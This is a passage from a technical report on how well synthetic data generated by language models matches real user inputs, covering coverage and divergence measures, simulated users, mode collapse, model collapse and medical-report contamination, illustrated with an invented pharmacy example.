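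*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) treats these nearest-neighbour scores as different estimates of the end points of precision and recall curves. The density score also becomes unreliable as samples grow, according to *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024).

### Divergence over clusters

A developer can also pool the real and generated points, group them into clusters with an algorithm such as k-means, and calculate the share of real points, P(c), and the share of generated points, Q(c), that fall in each cluster c. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over clusters of P(c) × ln(P(c)/Q(c)). This is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over real inputs, so it is large when the generator misses things that real users do. The backward divergence swaps P and Q and is large when the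 generator produces things that real users don't. Both are zero if the shares match exactly.

If the clusters were the pharmacy's four kinds of message, the forward divergence would be infinite, because Q is zero for two of them. Developers avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, which is called smoothing. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated messages and 0.25 added to each count, the forward divergence is 0.61 and the backward divergence is 0.22. With 10,000 of each, the forward divergence rises to 0.84, although the shares haven't changed. A forward KL value therefore means little on its own, and a developer should compare it only with values from the same procedure. The most useful comparison is with the divergence between two samples of real inputs, which shows how much of the value is due to chance.

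The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It needs no smoothing and ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.693), which it reaches when the two sets share no clusters. However, it doesn't show whether the generator misses real behaviour or produces behaviour absent from the real inputs.

### A classifier that tells real from generated

Another measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell real inputs from generated ones. When there are equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the largest gap in probability between P and Q. That gap is 25 percentage points for the pharmacy, so a classifier that could recognise only what kind of message each input is would reach 62.5%.

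A trained classifier may score far higher because, as with the generated animal pictures, it can pick up traces of the generator that don't matter for the task, such as punctuation and words the generator uses often.

The classifier's individual predictions are more useful than its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a message an 80% chance of being real, the message's density ratio is about 80/20, or 4. The developer can sort the real messages by this ratio and read those with the highest values to see what the generator leaves out.

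### Scores that need no real sample

Some popular scores use only the generated set. Vocabulary size is the number of different words in the set, and Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by their total number. The Vendi score is an effective number of different items, calculated from the entropy of a table of similarities between all pairs of items. Four identical messages score 1, two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 2, and four messages with nothing in common score 4.

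These scores measure diversity but cannot measure coverage, because they are calculated without any real inputs. If carers began to send half of the pharmacy's messages, coverage would fall from 90% to 46%, but the generated set's vocabulary, Distinct-n and Vendi score would not change.

A diversity score is more informative when compared with the same score for real data. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared language models' short continuations of text openings with the continuations in the models' own training text. They used a conditional version of the Vendi score, which measures the variety of the continuations after removing the variety that comes from the openings. For OLMo, the training text scored 339, while the model's continuations scored 297 when the researchers sampled freely from its probabilities and 219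 when they always took the most probable next word piece. A score below that of the real data suggests that the generated data lacks some variety, but an equal score would not show that the two contain the same things.

### Estimating the kinds that nobody has listed

A sample of real inputs can also miss some kinds of input. A kind that makes up 0.2% of the pharmacy's messages has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of future inputs that will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of inputs in the sample. If 15 kinds appear exactly once among 500 real messages, the estimate is 3%.

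To see why, we can set aside each of the 500 messages in turn and check whether the other 499 include another of its kind. Exactly 15 messages have no match, because each is the only one of its kind. So 15 times out of 500, a message was new relative to the rest of the sample.

The 3% is the estimated share of messages that would still be uncovered if the pharmacy's developer read all 500 messages and had the generator write examples of every kind found in them. The developer can estimate the share that is uncovered now from the fraction of the 500 that belong to kinds missing from the generated set.

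The estimate is rough, because another sample might easily have had 10 or 20 kinds that appeared once instead of 15, which would give 2% or 4%. It also assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the sample, so 500 messages from July are a poor guide to the kinds that arrive in flu season. The result also depends on how finely the reader divides the messages into kinds. If every message counts as its own kind, all 500 appear once and the estimate is 100%. If the formula is applied to generated messages, it estimates only what the generator has yet to produce.

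### Simulated users compared with real ones

Simulated users are language models that play the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use them to train and test assistants. They are a good case for these measures, because large collections of real conversations exist for comparison. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations. The real ones came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had through a public chatbot page. The method has five steps:

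1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each real conversation.
2. The simulator receives this goal and pursues it in a new conversation with a fixed assistant.
3. Another language model describes the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation. It covers six aspects, including how the user makes requests, gives background, responds and writes, and it leaves out words that reveal the topic.
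4. An embedding model turns the descriptions into points, and k-means divides the pooled points into 500 clusters.
5. The researchers compute the divergences between the real and simulated shares of the clusters.

The baseline pairs each real conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The forward KL divergence between the two sets was 0.025 for coding and 0.016 for writing. For GPT-5.4, one of the two closest general-purpose models, the divergence from real users was 0.261 for coding and 0.482 for writing, or about 10 and 30 times the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same. Larger models were not consistently better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

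Smoothing lowers these KL figures. On writing style in coding conversations, the small model Qwen3.5-2B has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.682, so it shares almost no clusters with real users. Its forward KL divergence is only 0.622, but it would be several times larger without smoothing.

The simulators matched real users fairly closely in what they requested and what background they gave, but much less closely in how they wrote. For coding, GPT-5.4's forward KL divergence was 0.164 for requests and 0.402 for communication style. The researchers also looked for terms that distinguished clusters dominated by real users from those dominated by simulated ones. For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse messages and blunt commands, and produced too many greetings, thanks and expressions of enthusiasm, even though every simulator's prompt said that people make typos and are too lazy to type much.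 The shortage of fragments in the invented pharmacy example is therefore realistic.

Combining simulators helped when they behaved differently. The researchers picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together had a forward KL divergence of 0.236 for coding, lower than either alone. A mixture includes every behaviour that either simulator produces, though at a lower frequency, so mixing helps most when the two simulators miss different behaviours. Pairing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave 0.364, worse than Gemma's 0.311 alone. Even the best pair remained far from the real-user baseline.

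UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, had the lowest forward KL divergence for writing, at 0.392. But it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its results.

Some of the measured gap may come from the experimental set-up. The real users talked to ChatGPT models while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The summary of the goal may also omit context that shaped the real user's behaviour. The comparison covers only English conversations from a site that probably attracts many programmers, and it doesn't test whether a smaller divergence leads to a better model.

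### How far the result depends on the embedding and the clusters

The study's results depended most on what the researchers embedded. When they embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, most of the gap for coding disappeared.

| Simulator | Coding, raw text | Coding, described behaviour | Writing, raw text | Writing, described behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.056 | 0.261 | 0.300 | 0.482 |
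| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.260 | 0.323 | 0.482 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.044 | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.605 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.152 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 0.392 |

The likely reason is that each simulator received a goal from a real conversation, so the topics match, and embeddings of raw text mostly reflect topic. The choice of embedding also changes how the simulators rank. For coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks the closest of these four to real users on raw text but the farthest on behaviour. Both embeddings are valid, but they measure different things. A pharmacy developer who embeds raw messages might find that the generated and real ones mention the same medicines and conclude that the generated set covers everything, even though no carer appears in it.

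Later choices mattered less. Across three embedding models, the rankings of the simulators by forward KL divergence correlated at 0.86 to 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). Changing the clustering algorithm gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and using between 50 and 2,000 clusters gave at least 0.96. To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, against 33% by chance. These checks all used descriptions by the same language model, so any aspect of behaviour it failed to describe would be missing from all of them.

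The size of the gap can change with the number of clusters even when the ranking does not. Before smoothing, merging clusters can only lower a KL divergence or leave it unchanged. If the pharmacy put fragments, mixed-language messages and carers' messages into one cluster, the forward divergence would be 0.32 instead of infinite, and with a single cluster for everything it would be zero. Very fine clusters overstate the gap, because even two samples of real inputs then differ by chance.

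Embeddings can also fail on data unlike the network's training data. Naeem and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs often gave unexpected results on other types of image. For handwritten digits and pictures of sound frequencies, an untrained network with random parameters gave more sensible scores. A pharmacy could face the same problem if its embedding model was trained mostly on edited English prose and places all fragments close together.

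For each simulator, Mehri and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the embedded descriptions from 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations. The classifiers identified the simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, and simulators that were easier to identify generally had larger divergences.

### Simulated customers

The gap can be measured without embeddings by counting specific features of the text. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks from an existing test of customer-service agents. The simulators had the same tasks and talked to the same agent. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the human turns, so the density ratio for these short turns is 29. GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its turns,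 compared with 15.3% for people.

In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer had it. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. Simulated customers this cooperative make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A test that uses generated inputs can therefore overstate performance, as the pharmacy's synthetic test did.

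Prompting the simulator to behave more realistically had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show uncertainty and frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share containing dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The simulator's score on a 100-point index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

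UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on this index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to imitate people, was nearly level with GPT-5.4 on the coding conversations from WildChat but scored only 46.9 here. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised simulators had unusual results partly because they struggle to follow complex role-playing instructions. A simulator that resembles users in one setting may not do so in another, so a developer can't rely on a score published for a different task.

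The recruited people were also acting, and someone with a real cancelled flight may write differently. The index mostly compares averages, such as the share of polite turns, and these can match even when whole kinds of customer are missing. The word lists used to calculate these averages are also approximate.

### When simulated users push back

A generator can also produce a behaviour about as often as people do, but in the wrong situations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1%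 of each.

Whether Luna pushed back depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back after 16% of the endorsements that a language model judged correct and 58% of those it judged incorrect. For real users, the rates were only 7% and 12%. Luna often corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

Other simulators came closer to real users, who pushed back 12 percentage points more often after challenges than after endorsements. The difference was 8 points for Sol 6.1, another GPT model. On a smaller set of 200 conversations, it was 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, against about 12 for real users. However, all three models pushed back too often overall. Opus did so after 43% of challenges and Sonnet after 50%, roughly twice as often as people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearer to the human frequencies, pushing back after 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of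 endorsements, but the sample was too small to distinguish its difference from either Luna's or real users'.

Showing Luna real users' replies from similar situations brought its overall frequency of pushback closer to that of real users, but did not make it respond more to challenges than to endorsements. Huang's result for Luna depends partly on what counts as pushback. After challenges, Luna often restated its request with phrases like "I meant", and if all such replies count, the gap between Luna and real users disappears. A closer reading supports counting only a third to a half of them, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

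For a narrow model that reads whole conversations, such as an activation probe, a developer should compare how often each combination of situation and reaction appears in the synthetic and real data. The training set could match the real data in how often assistants challenge users and how often users push back, yet still contain too few users who push back when an assistant challenges them.

### Testing the measures themselves

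Researchers can test a measure by creating a gap on purpose and checking whether the score drops. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal, missing requirements, stopping too early or accepting broken work. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores were higher for simulators that accepted broken work than for unaltered ones. The researchers' own set detected all ten, although they had designed it with such faults in mind. It checks individual conversations as well as overall patterns, because simulated users can match real ones as a group while pursuing the wrong goal in some of them.

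The pharmacy's developer could run the same check by replacing every generated fragment with a full sentence. With large, equal samples and k = 5, the coverage score should fall from about 82% to 69%. If the score barely changes, the embedding probably doesn't distinguish fragments from sentences, and a high score would not show that the training data covers fragments.

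## How generators lose variety

GPT-4o's training text must have included vast numbers of short, blunt messages, yet the model rarely wrote any when researchers had it play an airline or shop customer. This kind of narrowing is usually called mode collapse. The mode of a distribution is its most common value, and in mode collapse a generator's outputs repeat or resemble one another more often than examples from the population it should represent.

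The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second checks whether they look real. Training rewards the generator when its images pass the check, even if it produces only a few kinds of image. A generator that should draw all ten digits may do well for a while by drawing only convincing 1s. Once the checking network learns to reject those, the generator may switch to 7s, and training can keep cycling between digits without ever reaching a stage at which the generator draws all ten.

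Pretraining discourages language models from omitting kinds of text that appear in their training data. A model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and it incurs a large penalty whenever it gives a very low probability to what actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), and usually train it further using people's judgements of which answers are better (preference training). Most generators of synthetic data have gone through both of these later stages.

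The opposite of mode collapse is over-dispersion, in which outputs vary more than the population does. A generator that wrote the pharmacy's four kinds of message equally often would be over-dispersed. Model collapse, despite its similar name, develops over several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, whereas mode collapse can affect a single generator trained only on human text.

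### How raters' preferences narrow the output

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this tendency affects the ratings used in preference training. They use the term typicality bias to mean that raters favour a typical answer over an unusual one that is just as good.

Their argument can be followed with a little algebra. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y before preference training. Suppose the reward for that answer is its true quality u(y) plus a bonus for being typical:

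r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The number α measures the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a new distribution π with a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The best solution is known to be proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into another power of π₀(y), which gives:

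π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Answers of equal quality have the same last factor, so their new shares depend only on their old probabilities, raised to a power above 1. Any such power shifts probability from the rarer answers to the more common ones.

Suppose the pharmacy's generator initially wrote the four kinds of message exactly as often as customers do, and that α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the following result.

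| Kind of message | Share before | Share after | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence question | 70% | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| Terse fragment | 20% | 7.5% | 2.7 |
| Mixed languages | 8% | 1.2% | 6.7 |
| Carer writing about someone else | 2% | 0.07% | 27 |

Carers' messages fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,340, and a set of 1,000 generated messages has a 47% chance of containing none. With a power of 3, they would fall to about 1 in 44,000.

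The table treats each kind as a single possible output, but messages of each kind come in many wordings. The power applies to each wording separately, so a kind with more varied wordings loses more of its share. If carers' messages had ten times as many equally likely wordings as each of the other kinds, their share would fall by roughly another factor of ten.

The penalty does little to protect rare kinds of message. It is a backward KL divergence, so it stays small when the new model stops producing one of them. Dropping all carers' messages and keeping the rest in the same proportions would give a divergence of only 0.02.

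To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

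This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but some of that preference may be justified, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may be easier to understand. We also can't work out the power for a particular generator from this estimate alone. The power depends on β, which developers choose, and the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

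### Asking for several outputs with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no further training. If a developer asks a collapsed model for one joke about coffee, it will probably give the most typical one. If the developer instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a set of different jokes. The developer can also ask only for outputs with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied text.

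When asked directly to name a US state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet assigned to the states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12).

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, and another model solved them. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the questions and solutions and tested them on three existing mathematics benchmarks.

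| How the generator received its request | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No synthetic data (models as they were) | 32.8% |
| One question at a time | 30.6% |
| Five questions at a time | 34.3% |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time made the models worse on average. Asking for five questions at once improved results by 3.7 points over that baseline, and adding probabilities improved them by another 1.8, so about two-thirds of the basic method's advantage came from requesting several questions together.

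Other researchers found no clear benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts on simple questions with many valid answers. In up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the valid ones when asked to list all it could, but 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A developer should therefore try asking for a plain list before asking for probabilities as well.

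Neither method can supply the pharmacy's real frequencies. The probabilities a generator states reflect the text it learned from, and web text isn't a sample of what customers send to a pharmacy. Zhang and colleagues found a related limit when models simulated people being asked to donate to charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the amounts donated closer to those of real participants, but the simulated replies were still harder to read than people's. For the pharmacy, the generated messages could similarly cover a wider range of situations but still describe them in full, careful sentences.

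### When the narrowing begins

Typicality bias in ratings can't fully explain the loss of variety, because output narrows before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, through its training and measured how much its poems differed from one another. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Verbalized Sampling kept it at about 30% throughout. Part of the drop after supervised fine-tuning may be harmless, since base models often wander off topic, which also counts as variety.

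Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, look for the cause even earlier, in the base model. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the desired format. None of these metaphors dealt with the topics tested later or used the images the model came to favour. The model still showed clear favourites, such as comparing time to a river. They conclude that the base model already had the preference and that fine-tuning revealed it.

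They then tried to introduce new preferences. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the most common answer was still a river. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn it. So fine-tuning needs more examples to introduce an unusual output than to strengthen a familiar one.

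Even without fine-tuning, a few words in the prompt could produce the same narrowing. When Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete a sentence about time, the results varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river and 85% of OLMo 3's compared it to a thief. However, they tested only five topics and one type of writing, and did not examine the pretraining text to see where the favourite metaphors came from. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the templates that mark turns in a chat also make a model's outputs more alike, even at a high sampling temperature.

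Pretraining itself causes some loss of variety. Besides OLMo, Wu and Farnia tested two older base models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and all three produced less varied text than their training text. With free sampling, the shortfall was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo and 12% for OLMo. It rose to about a third when the researchers always chose the most probable next piece of text. Image generators had a similar gap. For a given set of captions, real photographs scored 40.5 for variety and images from the generator SDXL scored 30.3.

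How much each training stage reduces variety probably differs between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes most of the loss to preference training, and another study that traced generated stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. A developer who uses a commercial generator usually can't investigate its training, but can compare its output with real inputs.

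### Larger generators and generators from other companies

Choosing a stronger model may not prevent mode collapse. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes write stories, then used another model to label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely also produced less variety, and adding more examples of the same type made this worse. The researchers argue that fine-tuning data covers a narrower range than pretraining text, and that larger models learn this range more accurately.

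Using generators from different companies may add less variety than expected. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, and measured the similarity of embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, all 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers was about a weaver.

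These similarities are hard to interpret because the researchers had no human answers to the same requests. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Fifty people describing the same phone case would also use many of the same words. The study shows that models from different companies give similar answers, but not how much more similar they are than people's answers would be.

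Generators may share gaps in coverage. Two assistants with similar training may both leave out carers, for example, and mixing their output would then not help. More random sampling didn't solve the problem either. When Jiang and colleagues used a method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, 61% of answer pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

### Too little variety, too much, and what real data can fix

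*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) disputes the view that low variety is built into language models. It measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are the same. The collision ratio is the generator's collision probability divided by that of the population it should represent. A ratio above 1 indicates too little variety (mode collapse), and a ratio below 1 indicates too much (over-dispersion).

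The chance that two of the pharmacy's real messages are of the same kind is 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02², or 0.537. After the squaring described earlier, the chance rises to 0.839, which gives a collision ratio of 1.56. If the generator wrote each kind equally often, the chance would be 0.25 and the ratio 0.47.

A ratio of 1 means the amount of variety is right, but does not show which kinds of output provide it. A generator that wrote 70% full-sentence questions, 20% formal letters, 8% poems and 2% shopping lists would have a ratio of exactly 1 but cover none of the fragments, mixed-language messages or messages from carers.

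The researchers show that training on a limited sample can raise or lower the ratio. If a developer fine-tuned the same model many times on different samples, random differences between the resulting models would raise the expected ratio, as would the square of their average error. A third term raises the ratio when the errors add probability to outputs that are already common and lowers it when they shift probability towards uncommon ones. If this term is negative enough, the generator varies too much. The researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities and found ratios both above and below 1.

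They also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the population to the generator. In the squared pharmacy example, the difference is 0.30 and the limit is 0.48. So as a generator gets closer to the real distribution, its variety must approach the real level.

To test this on human data, Skobelev and colleagues asked four small language models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers varied too little. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The share of model answers that went to each option also came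 much closer to the share among real respondents.

Smaller samples could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering. In a separate test on human-written solutions to coding problems, the four models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Both Qwen models varied too much and both Gemma models too little, and fine-tuning on real programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

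Fine-tuning moves a model's variety towards that of its fine-tuning data, which explains the apparent conflict between this result and the finding by Springer and colleagues that more fine-tuning reduces variety. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from the population they wanted to match, while Springer and colleagues studied instruction data that was narrower than the pretraining text.

The remedy therefore requires real data from the right population. The pharmacy's developer has none before the service opens, and generating more messages can't replace it. The figure of 3,000 also comes from surveys with a short list of possible answers to each question, and free text may well need more. Among 3,000 real pharmacy messages, about 60 would come from carers, but a kind of message that makes up 1 in 1,000 would appear about three times. A developer with that many real messages could also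 label them and train the narrow model on them directly. Fine-tuning a generator makes more sense when labelling is expensive or when the messages are too private to keep in a training set.

More preference data doesn't necessarily help either. Skobelev and colleagues separate the error caused by a limited sample from the difference between the ideal result of preference training and the human population. More data can shrink the sampling error, but the difference can remain however much the developer collects.

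### Why rare cases disappear first in model collapse

Model collapse adds to the variety lost by a single generator, because each new model trained on the previous model's outputs can lose more cases. Suppose a model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and a developer samples 1,000 of its outputs to train the next model. A case with a true frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If the next model learns only from that sample, it gives the case zero probability, and the case cannot reappear in later generations. The chance that the case has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and 73% after five. A case with a frequency of 1 in 10 would almost certainly survive all five.

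If each generation also squares the frequencies, rare cases vanish much faster. The pharmacy's carers would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,340 after one generation and about 1 in 1.5 million after two.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described the general process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early model collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. This can be hard to notice because average performance may stay the same or even improve. In late model collapse, the model confuses different concepts and loses most of its variety. The causes are limited samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. After nine generations, one of their language models responded to a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

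Sampling settings can remove rare cases even in the first generation. Many developers use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable next pieces of text until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, and discards the rest. If the pharmacy's generator chose the kind of message in a single step, this setting would keep full sentences and fragments and discard the other two kinds. In practice the cut applies to each piece of text, so it affects the kinds of message less directly.

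Dohmatob and colleagues analyse such cuts in *A Tale of Tails* (2024). Their simplest model memorises the correct answer for every input it sees, so it can fail only on inputs missing from its training data. If the generator produces only the k most common inputs, the error can't fall below the total probability of the rest. For example, if the i-th most common input has a probability proportional to 1/i² and the generator produces only the top 100, more synthetic data reduces the error only until it levels off at about 0.6%. A limited sample has a similar effect, because it leaves out most of the very rare inputs.

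Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these results depend on discarding the old data. If developers add generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it, collapse does not occur. A rare example in the original data stays in every later training set, although its share shrinks. They consider this more realistic because older text stays on the internet when new models appear. However, keeping the old data doesn't add anything that was missing from it, and a developer who started with only generated messages has no human data to keep.

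### What happened to rare findings in medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied this process when nobody keeps the real data. Hospitals already use language models to draft reports, and those drafts may end up in the training data of later models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it generate an equal number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the generated reports, and repeated this for four generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy, so the damage had to come from the data.

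The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, but they still mentioned common diagnoses such as pneumonia.

Simple measures of variety, such as vocabulary size, could miss the damage. Repeated training of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, more than tripled the vocabulary of 1,000 eye-clinic notes, from 11,195 to 37,456 words. Much of the increase came from irrelevant text, and the terms doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

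The most worrying result came from a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each generation received the same 9,781 real images but learned from reports written by the previous one. Over four generations, the false reassurance rate, which measures how often a report stated that there were no acute findings when the X-ray showed a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, so the model was giving nearly the same text for different patients. Real images did not prevent this decline when the reports paired with them had lost the rare findings. Detection of collapsed lungs fell in one of the paper's analyses and rose sharply in another, so those figures are best left out of the assessment.

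He and colleagues also tested three ways to limit the damage, using 5,000 reports per generation. They measured perplexity on real reports. Higher perplexity means a model predicts the text less well.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| Generated reports only | 211.5 |
| Growing number of generated reports, up to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
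| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Replacing a quarter of the generated reports with real ones prevented most of the rise in perplexity, while generating five times as many reports made the rise larger. A filter that kept generated reports close to real ones and favoured real reports far from the average barely changed perplexity but raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. Both figures are far below the initial 6,025 words, so a model can predict real reports fairly well and still write very repetitive ones. The researchers recommend at least 50% to 75% real data but note that the right share may differ elsewhere.

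### What applies to a narrow model trained once

A typical narrow model learns from one generation of output, so most of these repeated losses don't apply to it. The pharmacy's classifier produces labels rather than messages, so its mistakes can't change what customers write. Retraining it on real customer messages would add the kinds of message that the synthetic data lacked. Model collapse becomes a risk if the developer keeps fine-tuning the generator on its own earlier messages and never adds real ones.

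The first synthetic generation can still lose many specialised terms. In another experiment by He and colleagues, on 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 464 in that generation, while the whole vocabulary shrank by only 4%. Perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 81. The generator was again GPT-2, and a current model would probably preserve more.

The same researchers compared classifiers trained on 5,000 generated chest X-rays with classifiers trained on 5,000 real ones, testing both on 500 real images. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training on generated images lowered AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement.

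A developer who trains only once can recover some lost variety by generating more data, although this fails over repeated generations of training. If mode collapse has reduced carers' messages to 1 in 1,340, a set of 10,000 will contain about seven, and the developer can find them and request more like them. This works only if the generator still occasionally produces that kind of message and the developer recognises it as something real customers send.

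## Models trained on generated data and tested on real data

A generator may leave out some kinds of input without doing much harm, because a narrow model can sometimes handle kinds of input missing from its training data. Researchers can measure the harm by training one copy of the model on synthetic data and another on real data, then comparing their results on real test data.

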